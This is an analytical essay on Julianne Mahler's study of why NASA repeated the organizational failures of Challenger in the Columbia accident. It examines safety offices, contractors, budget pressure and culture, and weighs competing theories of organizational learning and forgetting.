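# Mahler's study of why NASA lost Columbia after the lessons of Challenger

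## What happened to Challenger and Columbia, and what did Mahler ask about them?

NASA, the United States space agency, lost the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, a little over a minute after launch, and the shuttle Columbia on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. A shuttle's main parts were a winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external tank of liquid propellant, and two solid-fuel rocket boosters attached to the tank. A joint in one of Challenger's boosters leaked, and a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's tank and made a hole in the orbiter's wing. People inside the program had known about both faults for years.

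NASA made many changes after Challenger, but investigators looking into the loss of Columbia 17 years later found much the same failings in how the agency ran the shuttle. Julianne G. Mahler, who taught government and politics at George Mason University, studied the problem in a book written with Maureen Hogan Casamayou. In *Organizational Learning at NASA*, Mahler (2009) asks how an agency so committed to acquiring knowledge could fail to retain what it learned from Challenger.

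### The booster joint

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Where two segments met, the rim of one (the tang) fitted into a slot in the other (the clevis), and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap against burning gas. The second ring was a backup. Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint tighter. In 1977 its engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened instead, by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch.

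According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, but engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama that managed the boosters, thought it would. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesigned tang. He wrote two more memos to superiors, in January 1978 and January 1979, which his colleague John Miller signed. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure." The commission found no reply to Miller. Ray also visited two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one thought NASA was asking more of the ring than its makers had intended.

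In November 1980 NASA nonetheless listed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its total failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. A year later, the shuttle's second flight eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint. Nobody raised the erosion at the top-level readiness review for the next launch. By late 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring was unreliable and removed the R from the joint's rating, but NASA kept flying the shuttle.

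In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three nights of unprecedented cold on the pad, and hot gas burned past the first O-ring and reached the second, which hinted that temperature mattered. A year later, cold weather was forecast for Challenger's launch. The night before, according to NASA's history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, Thiokol's engineers warned that the weather could freeze the O-rings and cause a disaster, but company executives and Marshall's project managers refused to ask for a delay. Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but its management then reversed the advice. The officials who made the final decision didn't know about the initial advice or the engineers' continuing opposition, and the Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known. The leak was visible on film 58 seconds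 into the flight. About 15 seconds later, the flame had burned through the hydrogen tank and the vehicle broke up.

### The foam

The external tank held liquid hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit, so it needed a foam coating to prevent ice from forming on it. NASA's design requirements prohibited the shedding of any debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle, and the orbiter's heat shield was designed to withstand only tiny impacts, below 0.006 foot-pounds. On the first flight, in 1981, debris came off and hit Columbia harder than that, and the orbiter needed more than 300 new tiles.

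Foam kept falling, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, or 82 percent. (Mahler's first chapter gives 65 of 70, which would be 93 percent. The board's figure is correct, and the error doesn't weaken her argument.) Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. The board confirmed seven losses from that spot in 72 adequately photographed flights, including one on Columbia's last flight. NASA had missed two of the seven until the board made it go back through the pictures.

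Foam had even come up in the Challenger inquiry. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, described pieces of tank insulation hitting an orbiter and cited the episode as an example of how well the program managed risk.

Two later flights were much stronger warnings. In December 1988 debris, probably from the nose of a booster, left 707 marks on the orbiter Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate. The mission's commander later told the board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. In October 2002 a 4 by 5 by 12 inch chunk of foam came off the left bipod ramp and struck one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA's photo analysts wanted managers to classify it as an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have required someone to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers chose a lower category, an "action,"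 and its deadline slipped until after the next two scheduled flights. One reason the tank's project manager gave for continuing to fly was that foam had not seriously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights.

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, and 81.7 seconds later foam from the same ramp broke away and hit the left wing. Analysts found the strike on film the next day. NASA engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers believed that foam could not bring down an orbiter and did not obtain them. The board counted at least eight further "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, in a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduced. On February 1, during re-entry, superheated air entered the wing through the hole the foam had made. At 8:54 a.m. mission control noticed that four temperature sensors in the left wing had stopped working, and by 9:00 the orbiter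 was breaking up over Texas.

### Two investigations

President Reagan's commission on Challenger, which takes its name from its chairman, William Rogers, took its oath on February 6, 1986 and reported four months later. It blamed the design of the joint, and it also blamed the way NASA had come to launch with it. Its nine recommendations, adopted unanimously, asked NASA to:

1. redesign the booster joint, under independent oversight;
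2. give the shuttle's program manager real authority over the NASA centers, bring astronauts into management and set up a shuttle safety panel;
3. review every critical part and its hazard analysis;
4. create a safety office independent of the programs it oversaw, headed by an official who reported directly to the NASA administrator;
5. improve communications, in particular by curing Marshall's tendency to keep problems to itself;
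6. make landings safer;
7. look again at ways to abort a launch and to get a crew out;
8. set a flight rate that its resources could support;
9. tighten maintenance of the most critical items.

About half of the Rogers Commission's recommendations concern hardware and its upkeep, where an inspector can see whether the work has been done. The rest call for changes in authority, information and pace, which are easier to announce than to verify. The commission asked for only one progress report, due after a year.

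The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) had a broader mandate. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. The board gave organizational causes as much weight as the physical one. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board as writing that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam." Sally Ride, the former astronaut who served on both panels, spoke of "echoes" of Challenger.

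Mahler was most interested in the board's conclusion that NASA "is not functioning as a learning organization." The board argued for this in a chapter on NASA's structure, culture and safety system, and illustrated it elsewhere in the report by comparing Columbia with the 1988 Atlantis flight. On the Atlantis flight, controllers had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robot arm as soon as they knew of the strike. In 2003 managers declined to have Columbia's crew look. The cases are not quite alike, since Columbia was not carrying a robot arm, but managers also passed up pictures taken from outside the orbiter, which would not have required one.

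The board's report also contains two statements that do not quite agree. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed." A few pages later it granted that NASA had made many of the recommended changes, but found that they "were undone over time by management actions." Mahler's book is largely an attempt to find out whether NASA never fixed the causes or fixed them and later undid the fixes, since either would have left the same problems in place.

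### The book and its two questions

Georgetown University Press published the book in March 2009. The first part describes the accidents and defines organizational learning. The second devotes a chapter to each of four causes that the investigations had identified: NASA's structures for processing information, its relations with contractors, political and budgetary pressure, and organizational culture. The third discusses what public agencies in general can learn from the case. In 2010 the book won the best book award from the American Society for Public Administration's section on research.

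Mahler first asks what it means to say that NASA did not learn, and whether the evidence supports that charge. If it does, she then asks what got in the way. The order matters because "NASA failed to learn" can easily mean only that a second accident happened, in which case it explains nothing. To avoid that, she needs a definition of learning that somebody could check against the record without knowing about the second accident.

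### What counts as learning

Mahler gives her full definition of organizational learning in the second chapter, but the first names its core process, a "change in the understanding of causes and effects." Apple (2000), in *Evolution of the Forest Service Toward a Learning Organization*, reports an older definition in which Mahler described organizational learning as an organization's capacity to change itself in response to experience, and to watch its operations, surroundings and clients for signs of how well it is performing. The newer definition describes what happens when an organization uses that capacity. Combining the two, organizational learning is a lasting change in how an organization understands causes and effects in its work, built into its procedures and structure.

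Chapter 1 and Apple's summary together describe the processes this involves. Somebody has to notice that results are falling short, and people have to interpret what they have noticed. On interpretation, Apple cites a 1997 article in which Mahler argued that culture, which scholars usually blame for resistance to change, also supplies the terms in which people make sense of their experience. People then look for a better idea, in the agency's own history or among outside professionals, policy elites and management gurus. The idea has to win support inside the agency. Finally, the agency has to institutionalize it by building it into rules, offices, budgets and training so that it outlasts the people who learned it.

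The booster joint shows that an organization can go through much of the process of learning without completing it. NASA's engineers noticed the problem in 1977. Thiokol and Marshall then interpreted the same test in opposite ways. By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers had changed their minds about cause and effect and had changed an official classification to match. Yet the joint kept its design, and the people who decided to launch in January 1986 did not know its recent history, although the agency had plenty of information all along. Mahler similarly complains that most studies in her field establish only that an organization had information available from which it could have learned, because a change in understanding is so hard to observe.

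Mahler also holds that "Agencies naturally tend to learn." Their staff want programs to work, for professional, political or personal reasons, and adjust as they go. Learning therefore differs from management reforms such as total quality management or re-engineering, which consultants bring in from outside. Because she expects agencies to learn, Mahler asks what blocked learning at NASA.

Mahler focuses on ideas to correct accounts of government that explain change only by power, money, self-interest or legal mandates, though she grants that all of these remain in the background. This is a major concession in NASA's case, because political and budgetary pressure is one of her four causes, and it can keep an agency from acting on a lesson that everyone involved still believes.

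### Never learned, unlearned or forgotten

Her second set of questions has three possible answers. NASA may never have learned the lessons of Challenger. It may have unlearned them, deliberately discarding them in favor of another idea or priority. Or it may have learned them and then unintentionally forgotten them.

A hypothetical case shows how to tell these apart. Suppose an agency has an accident, and investigators tell it to set up an independent safety office. Seventeen years later, the agency has a second accident, and it has no working safety office.

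Perhaps there never was one. The archive would then hold a press release and maybe a box on an organization chart, but no record of a budget or staff. In memos from the months after the Challenger accident, managers would still explain it as bad luck with a single part.

The agency would instead have unlearned the lesson if it had opened the office and later closed it for a reason. There would be several years of salaries, inspections and disputes over delayed launches, followed by a signed, dated decision explaining the closure, for example that the office duplicated the contractor's own checks or cost more than the agency could afford. Whoever signed it would have known what the office was for and judged that something else mattered more.

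The office could weaken gradually through forgetting, leaving no decision for a researcher to find. For example, a specialist retires and no one fills the post, meetings slip from monthly to yearly, and new managers cannot say why the office exists. Its charter may still be in force at the time of the second accident.

An inspector who visited only on that morning would find no effective safety office in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what happened in the years between, and some cases would still be hard to classify. If the agency cuts every department by a fifth and the safety office doesn't survive, someone chose the cut without choosing to lose the lesson. If an office exists for 17 years with no power to stop anything, it looks like learning on the organization chart, but the agency may never have learned the lesson. The difference between unlearning and forgetting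 depends on what people intended, which archives tend to record badly.

Readers of the NASA case have used all three labels. In an endorsement on the publisher's page for Mahler and Casamayou's book, Eugene Bardach, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, describes NASA as learning some important safety lessons and then "un-learning" them. A review in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, quoted on the same page, refers to "non-learning and unlearning." UT News' *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) refers to "gradual forgetting," but the cause it gives, that meeting deadlines and avoiding launch delays became more and more important, sounds more like a change of priorities than a lapse of memory.

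### Working from the record

Mahler tests the three answers against documents from the period and uses no present-day interviews. Chapters 3 to 6 each cover one of the four causes, first comparing the two accidents on it and then tracing what NASA changed between them. The comparison comes first because the board charged that NASA had failed to learn from Challenger, and Columbia would be poor evidence of that if the two accidents did not share the same organizational flaws.

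Mahler avoided interviews because anyone asked after 2003 what they had thought about safety in 1995 would be recalling events from years before and would know how things turned out. Testimony and reports from the time record what people said before they knew the outcome.

NASA was one of the few agencies that could support a study like this, because Congress, government auditors, outside scholars, journalists, and its own internal panels had investigated it almost continuously, and much of the material was public. Mahler thought this made it possible, for once, to follow learning as it happened. Her other reasons for choosing NASA included its resemblance to other organizations that run complex and hazardous technology, such as those in energy production and national security.

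A weakness of the method is that much of this testimony is itself hindsight. Witnesses before the Rogers Commission spoke after Challenger, and witnesses before the CAIB spoke after Columbia, with reputations and careers at stake. The best evidence for her purpose is the routine documents NASA produced between the accidents, such as the October 2002 slides, whose author declared the tank "safe to fly with no new concerns." He was explaining what he believed about foam before it had killed anyone.

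## What did NASA change after Challenger, and what became of the changes?

NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster joint and return the shuttle to flight, on September 29, 1988. The repair held through all 87 missions between the two accidents. The organizational changes are harder to follow because NASA made some only in part and reversed others years later. The publisher's description of Mahler's book refers to the agency's "uneven efforts to institutionalize its own findings." That is a fair overall verdict, but the official record supports a more definite answer on each of her four causes, and the answers differ.

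### Safety offices and lines of command

The Rogers Commission found that NASA's safety staff had been "silent" before Challenger. They were missing from critical discussions, analyzed trends poorly and lacked adequate rules for reporting problems. The commission recommended an independent safety office with its own workforce and direct authority over safety work across the agency.

James Fletcher, the NASA administrator, created an Office of Safety, Reliability, and Quality Assurance at Headquarters in July 1986. Its head promptly began studies of in-flight anomalies, overtime and the shortage of spare parts. NASA also raised the number and status of its safety personnel, according to UT News. But Fletcher did not give the office the direct authority the commission had asked for. Each human space flight center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director, as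 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board explains in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003).

The centers' safety offices also got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization." GAO suggested that most of NASA's safety managers thought central funding would make them independent. NASA never introduced such funding, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003).

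By 2003 a program bought as much safety support from a center as its budget allowed. The shuttle's program manager was responsible for the vehicle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four safety roles across the center, the shuttle program and Headquarters. He advised the program on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for Headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work. NASA's inspector general had criticized the overlapping job descriptions in March 2001.

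The evidence on the safety office's independence fits the view that NASA never learned the lesson. The agency accepted that it needed a safety office, but not that the office needed its own money and power. A NASA-chartered assessment team repeated the criticism in 1999, as did an outside task force in 2002. The task force proposed giving safety officials one of three "keys" to a launch, so that they could stop it.

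The Rogers Commission found that project managers felt more loyal to their own centers than to the shuttle program, so NASA moved the program's management from Johnson Space Center to Headquarters in Washington. Daniel Goldin, who became administrator in 1992, thought a headquarters should set strategy and leave operations to others. In February 1996 he made Johnson the lead center again. Bryan O'Connor, who headed the shuttle program at Headquarters, objected that this would bring back the flawed structure NASA had before Challenger. Goldin heard him out several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned.

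This is an unusually clear case of unlearning, because the decision can be dated and the man who made it had heard what the old arrangement was for. O'Connor's supporting argument, that the shuttle had flown for ten years without a mishap under Headquarters, was weaker, because the shuttle flew for another seven years after the move before it had one.

Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006), in *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*, report that Sean O'Keefe, Goldin's successor, moved the program's management back to Headquarters. By 2002, though, only 12 civil servants there worked on the shuttle, down from 120 in 1993.

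One reform that NASA made after Challenger survived and did harm. NASA began classifying problems as "in-family" if they fell within its experience and "out-of-family" if they didn't, in order to direct attention to anything new. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had hit the orbiter so often that it counted as in-family and therefore got less attention. None of Mahler's three answers describes this well, since NASA kept the procedure and followed it.

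### Contractors

The Rogers Commission criticized NASA for making a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe rather than prove that it was safe. It also found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had tested the joint properly. When flights resumed, NASA had many layers of safety inspection. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, a team of government engineers and a team of contractor engineers checked each other's work as they prepared a shuttle for launch.

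Within three years of the return to flight, some people thought NASA had overreacted to the commission and built a bloated safety program. In early 1991 the agency set out to cut the shuttle's budget by 3 to 5 percent a year for five years. It then looked at the shuttle program's 86 contracts with 56 firms.

In March 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, advised NASA to hand shuttle operations to a single company, supervise it much less, and shrink the safety organization. It justified these changes by describing the shuttle as "a mature and reliable system." In 1988 Richard Truly, then NASA's head of space flight, had said the opposite: "We will always have to treat it like an R&D test program." The committee's written description shows that the understanding Mahler looks for had changed back within seven years.

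The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had set up after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, warned in May 1995 that the committee's assumption that the shuttle was mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps." In August José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that NASA's plan to drop the double check was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. In November NASA chose United Space Alliance, a company owned equally by Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, without a competition. NASA and the company signed the Space Flight Operations Contract on October 1, 1996.

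NASA tried to protect safety in its contract with United Space Alliance by requiring the company to pass safety "gates" before it could earn performance fees. The company also kept 35 percent of any savings. NASA moved from "oversight," in which its own staff inspected the work, to "insight," in which they relied more on reviews and performance data. It cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced people began managing the contract.

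Hazard analysis also became narrower. United Space Alliance delegated this work to Boeing, and by 2001 the shuttle program no longer required Boeing to analyze hazards to the shuttle as a whole. Boeing looked at one subsystem at a time, which made it hard to find dangers that involved several subsystems, such as debris from the tank hitting the wing.

It is less certain how much this contributed to the loss of Columbia. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the new arrangements in November 1996 and found no unacceptable risk. Marshall and its contractors successfully resisted moving the external tank under the contract, so the contract doesn't explain why foam fell off. But it did leave NASA with fewer engineers who could judge for themselves whether falling foam was dangerous. The contract also saved less than NASA had hoped, perhaps a little over $1 billion in the first six years.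 Its supporters had expected it to save $500 million to $1 billion every year by the early 2000s.

Unlearning best describes this case too. NASA's leaders gave up a costly double check because they had come to believe the shuttle no longer needed it.

### Money, people and the launch schedule

In 1986 the Rogers Commission blamed the rising flight rate for cutting into crew training and leaving the program short of spare parts. The pressure to fly eased somewhat after President Reagan stopped NASA from launching private satellites that August, and the Air Force and intelligence agencies stopped relying on the shuttle. From its return to flight until the loss of Columbia, the shuttle flew about six times a year.

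But the commission had asked for a flight rate that matched NASA's resources, and during the 1990s the resources shrank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published the program's budget and workforce year by year:

| | 1993 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle budget (millions of dollars, before inflation) | 4,053 | 2,961 | 3,270 |
| NASA staff on the shuttle | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,718 |
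| Of these, at Headquarters | 120 | 20 | 12 |
| Contractor staff on the shuttle | 26,310 | 17,281 | 15,744 |

The board estimated that the program's purchasing power fell by about 40 percent over the decade, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole. The 40 percent figure looks a little high for the years in the table. If the shuttle's costs rose at the rate the board used for NASA's total budget, its purchasing power fell by about a third between 1993 and 2002. The board probably measured from 1991, when its chart of shuttle spending begins. By either estimate, the shuttle program lost a much larger share of its purchasing power than NASA as a whole.

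The main reason was the International Space Station. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that NASA must cover any overruns on the station from its human space flight budget, and the shuttle was the only other large program in it. In 1997 alone NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

Early staff cuts seem to have done little damage. The National Academy of Public Administration reviewed them in 1994 and found that they came mainly from greater efficiency. NASA then decided it could cut another 5,900 people without compromising safety, and did so in fiscal years 1996 and 1997. The Kennedy Space Center's director, Roy Bridges, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff, especially safety staff. By early 2000, studies had convinced NASA's leaders that they had cut too much. They stopped the downsizing and announced that the human space flight centers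 would hire several hundred people. NASA had corrected this mistake, though the shuttle program's own workforce kept shrinking.

Schedule pressure also returned with the station. NASA had set February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the station, and technical delays on other flights had used up the slack. SpaceRef describes a screen saver distributed throughout NASA that counted down the seconds to a launch more than a year away. Staff worked evenings and weekends to meet the date. Columbia's last flight was a science mission that did not go to the station, but Gregory and colleagues note that NASA planned to modify the orbiter for station work as soon as it returned. Any delay would have pushed back later flights.

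Budget pressure is the hardest of the four causes to classify, because an agency can remember a lesson and still lack the money to act on it. In 1990 a White House committee under Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, found NASA "trying to do too much" and recommended that its budget grow by about 10 percent a year. Neither the White House nor Congress provided anything close to that. NASA's leaders could have dropped a major program, but they decided to keep them all and look for efficiencies. People told Goldin that budget cuts would affect the shuttle's safety, and in 1994 he said he thought this was "a bunch of crap." His role fits unlearning, but the politicians' role isn't really evidence about NASA's learning.

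### Culture

The commission had also found that NASA and Thiokol managers came to treat a violation of the joint's design as an acceptable risk. It suggested that past success had helped them forget that the shuttle was still experimental. NASA appointed new directors at Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy. It also stopped describing the shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is, but it kept planning launches as if a shuttle would be ready on or near any date it set.

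The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the human space flight culture had "remained intact." Its best evidence is that managers again reversed the burden of proof. In 2003 they asked the engineers studying the foam strike to show a "mandatory need" for pictures of the wing, although only the pictures could have shown whether the need existed. The managers did not tell the engineers how to show this need.

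Since 1996 the Navy's nuclear propulsion program had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers. Some senior NASA managers eventually attended the 143rd presentation of the Navy's Challenger seminar.

NASA seems mostly, though not entirely, to have failed to learn this lesson. Between the accidents, it grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracks in a strut assembly, because engineers could see how either fault might destroy a vehicle. Managers were willing to stop for a danger they recognized, but were much worse at asking whether they had misclassified a problem. They also faced less dissent about foam. The board found no series of increasingly worried memos like the one booster engineers had written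 before Challenger.

### The survey of NASA's managers

A year before Columbia was lost, GAO examined whether NASA's managers were passing on lessons. A House subcommittee had asked for the study after NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999. One of them, the Mars Polar Lander, sent back no data during its descent, even though NASA had learned from the loss of Mars Observer how important such data was.

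For *NASA* (2002), GAO sent a web questionnaire to every program and project manager in the agency in June and July 2001. Of 192 eligible managers, 115 (60 percent) returned usable answers. The figures have no sampling error because GAO contacted every manager, but the 77 who did not complete the survey may have held different views.

NASA had created an agency-wide database of lessons in 1995. It held more than 900 entries, and NASA's rules told managers to consult it before major milestones and to add to it. The survey showed how little they did so:

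- 27 percent had not known that the database existed.
- 43 percent had submitted nothing to it in the previous two years, and 23 percent had submitted something.
- 58 percent said that NASA's systems did not let them find the right lesson at the right time.
- 53 percent found the lessons useful less than a quarter of the time.
- 39 percent thought that applying lessons did only some or little good.

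Managers learned mostly from project reviews and colleagues, but NASA was losing experienced staff. Respondents also complained that they had no time and that admitting a mistake could damage a career. "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up," one wrote. NASA spent only $50,000 to $100,000 a year running the database, and it dropped a project to improve it after spending about $135,000.

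GAO's survey is the best evidence in the record that NASA forgot its lessons, and the respondents answered before Columbia was lost. But the survey covered the agency in general. GAO did not ask whether shuttle managers remembered the lessons of Challenger, and Goldin and O'Connor had clearly not forgotten them when they argued in the mid-1990s. A better database might not have helped with the foam either, because a database holds only what someone has already recognized as a lesson.

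### Had the causes been fixed?

The board's claim that the causes of Challenger "have not been fixed" reasonably describes what it found in 2003, but oversimplifies the 17 years between the accidents. Mahler words the finding more carefully, writing that the board saw little evidence of the recommended changes "at the time of the Columbia accident." NASA had run the shuttle from Headquarters for about a decade and had kept its double checks until the mid-1990s. The board's other statement, that managers had undone the changes over time, is accurate for these two changes but not for the safety offices' independence, which NASA never granted.

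The history of the foam suggests that Columbia might not have survived even if NASA had kept every reform it made after Challenger. Before October 2002, the last time NASA knew of foam coming off the left bipod ramp was about ten years earlier, when Headquarters was running the program, the deepest staff cuts had yet to come and the single contract did not exist. NASA recorded that loss as an anomaly, closed the matter and kept flying, much as it had done before Challenger. The cuts and the contract may help to explain why nobody stopped managers from giving the October 2002 loss a lower classification, but they cannot explain why NASA had already accepted falling foam when its reforms were at their strongest.

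## Why did the lessons not last?

If lessons fade over time, that can explain why NASA dropped reforms in the 1990s, but not why it had already accepted falling foam. The main accounts of the accidents differ in which of these facts they explain well.

### Barriers to learning in a public agency

Mahler thinks that anyone who wants an agency to learn should mostly remove obstacles, since the staff already have reasons to improve their programs. She ends the book with a chapter on the challenges of learning in public organizations and a set of general hypotheses.

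Mahler's four causes interfere with learning at different stages. The safety offices' lack of independence made problems harder to notice, and contracting out made them harder to interpret. Budget pressure made it hard to keep funding changes NASA had already adopted, and the culture led managers to treat each new loss of foam as no different from earlier ones.

Private firms face most of these obstacles too, but their directors can usually drop a product or spend more on safety once they see the need. NASA's leaders had less freedom, because Congress and the White House set their budget and authorized their missions. Mahler also notes that NASA fits the sociologist Charles Perrow's description of organizations prone to "normal accidents." The parts of their systems affect one another quickly and in ways nobody can fully predict, so Perrow expected occasional disasters however well people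 ran them. If the shuttle losses were accidents of this kind, the second would be weak evidence that NASA had failed to learn, but both faults were "low-tech," as Mahler puts it, and managers had known about them for years.

### How a known fault came to seem normal

Before Columbia was lost, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the Challenger launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She called the process behind it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

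Vaughan extended the argument to Columbia in a later chapter, *System Effects*. According to Vaughan, the shuttle came back from every mission with something wrong, so one more anomaly did not stand out. Sometimes a clean flight followed a damaged one, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage occurred in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. And when damage appeared on flight after flight, people took the repetition as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

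The shuttle's designers expected launches to damage some heat-shield tiles and budgeted for replacing them. So when debris hit Columbia on the first flight in 1981, NASA treated the damage as maintenance. It had therefore classified the foam problem before the reforms that followed Challenger. This helps to explain why engineers wrote no series of worried memos about foam, and why the reforms made so little difference to the problem.

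Vaughan adds two conditions that kept people from correcting such judgments. The first is what she calls a culture of production. Under it, NASA would stop flying for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but would not delay flights and spend money to fully study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The second is "structural secrecy", in which an organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals it. Senior officials at a launch review relied on the project engineers' own analysis, so they had little basis for overruling it.

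Mahler argues that forgetting is not a sufficient explanation, because it does not account for the outside pressures that persisted after Challenger. She thinks NASA learned "incomplete lessons." The Rogers Commission had mostly blamed managers' decisions and poor communication, and NASA responded by moving managers and rewriting procedures. This suggests a fourth answer besides Mahler's three, which is that an agency can faithfully learn a lesson that leaves out part of the cause.

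Vaughan overstates how faithfully NASA followed the commission's recommendations. She writes that it acted on each one, but she also reports that the new safety office never received the authority the commission wanted. The commission also asked for a flight rate that matched NASA's resources, which is hardly a lesson about individual error. The most useful part of her account is her narrow point about ambiguous evidence. NASA grounded the fleet over the fuel duct under much the same budget pressure and hierarchy, so those conditions alone can't explain why it kept flying despite the foam.

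### Swings between safety and other goals

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, describe a cycle in which a serious error pushes an organization toward safety and away from efficiency or innovation. The effect weakens with time, the other goals regain attention, and people make the decisions that lead to the next error. They built this theory from qualitative material on Challenger and Columbia, then tested it on every company that introduced a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

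That gave the researchers 146 companies, of which 48, or 33 percent, had a serious drug error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Serious errors could lead to a drug's withdrawal for safety reasons, the FDA's refusal to approve a new drug, or a new boxed warning on a label. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing, and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The researchers took these changes as signs of less attention to innovation and more to safety. The added caution later declined. Polidoro said that not one data point in the sample supported the idea that a company could be equally good at innovation and safety.

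The drug study is a real test outside NASA, and it fits how quickly NASA went from rebuilding its safety program to trimming it. But the changes it measures could have another explanation. After a rejection, a company may run more trials because the regulator wants them before it reconsiders the drug, and may file fewer patent applications because it has lost revenue.

The paper also uses "forgetting" more loosely than Mahler does. It includes complacency and staff turnover, but also pressure from investors and new executives with other priorities, which can lead to deliberate decisions that she would call unlearning. The difference matters because a reminder may help people who have forgotten a lesson but will do little for a manager who remembers it and thinks it costs too much. The cycle also doesn't explain the foam very well. According to the cycle, NASA should have been most cautious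 just after Challenger, but it kept accepting foam losses then.

In a larger study, *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined rocket launches by companies and governments in nine countries from 1957 to 2004. As strategy+business reports, the data covered more than 4,600 launches, including 426 failures, and organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. The researchers estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89 percent of the knowledge from a failure and 34 percent from a success. They also found that organizations learned little from near misses and small failures.

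If the 89 percent figure held year after year, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years, and only 14 percent would remain after 17. The loss of Challenger's lessons would then look fairly ordinary, and Mahler would have less need to explain it by causes particular to NASA. The finding on near misses supports her case more directly. Atlantis lost foam in October 2002 but came home safely, which gave managers a reason not to look harder at the problem.

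The statistics have a serious problem, however. Researchers in this field commonly estimate the chance of failure from the running totals of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that this method can produce evidence of learning where none exists. Each run of successes ends in a failure, so the risk seems to rise as successes accumulate within the run. The model offsets this false rise with an estimate that each past failure makes the next one less likely.

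To demonstrate this, Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 random events with a constant 1 percent chance of failure. Six failures occurred, and when they applied the standard method, the results showed statistically significant learning from them. They then used a different method on data from real liver transplants, measuring how surgeons did in the next few operations after a failure, and found no direct evidence of learning. They list Madsen and Desai's study among those with the standard design, though they say additional controls can weaken the bias. The launch result may hold up under a better analysis, but until someone does one, the 89 percent figure deserves little weight.

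### Was high reliability a fair standard?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board measured NASA against high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Researchers had developed the idea by studying nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centers. Boin and van Eeten (2013), in *The Resilient Organization*, list the traits such organizations share:

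- high technical competence throughout;
- a clear awareness of the events they must prevent;
- elaborate procedures for preventing them;
- a formal hierarchy that can give way to decentralized teams in an emergency;
- a culture of care, caution and individual responsibility for safety.

Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, objected that the board had misread and misapplied this research. They concluded that NASA's human spaceflight programs had never been high-reliability organizations and could not become them, and proposed judging NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead. Air traffic controllers handle familiar operations every day, whereas NASA flew an experimental vehicle a few times a year and learned something new about its faults each time.

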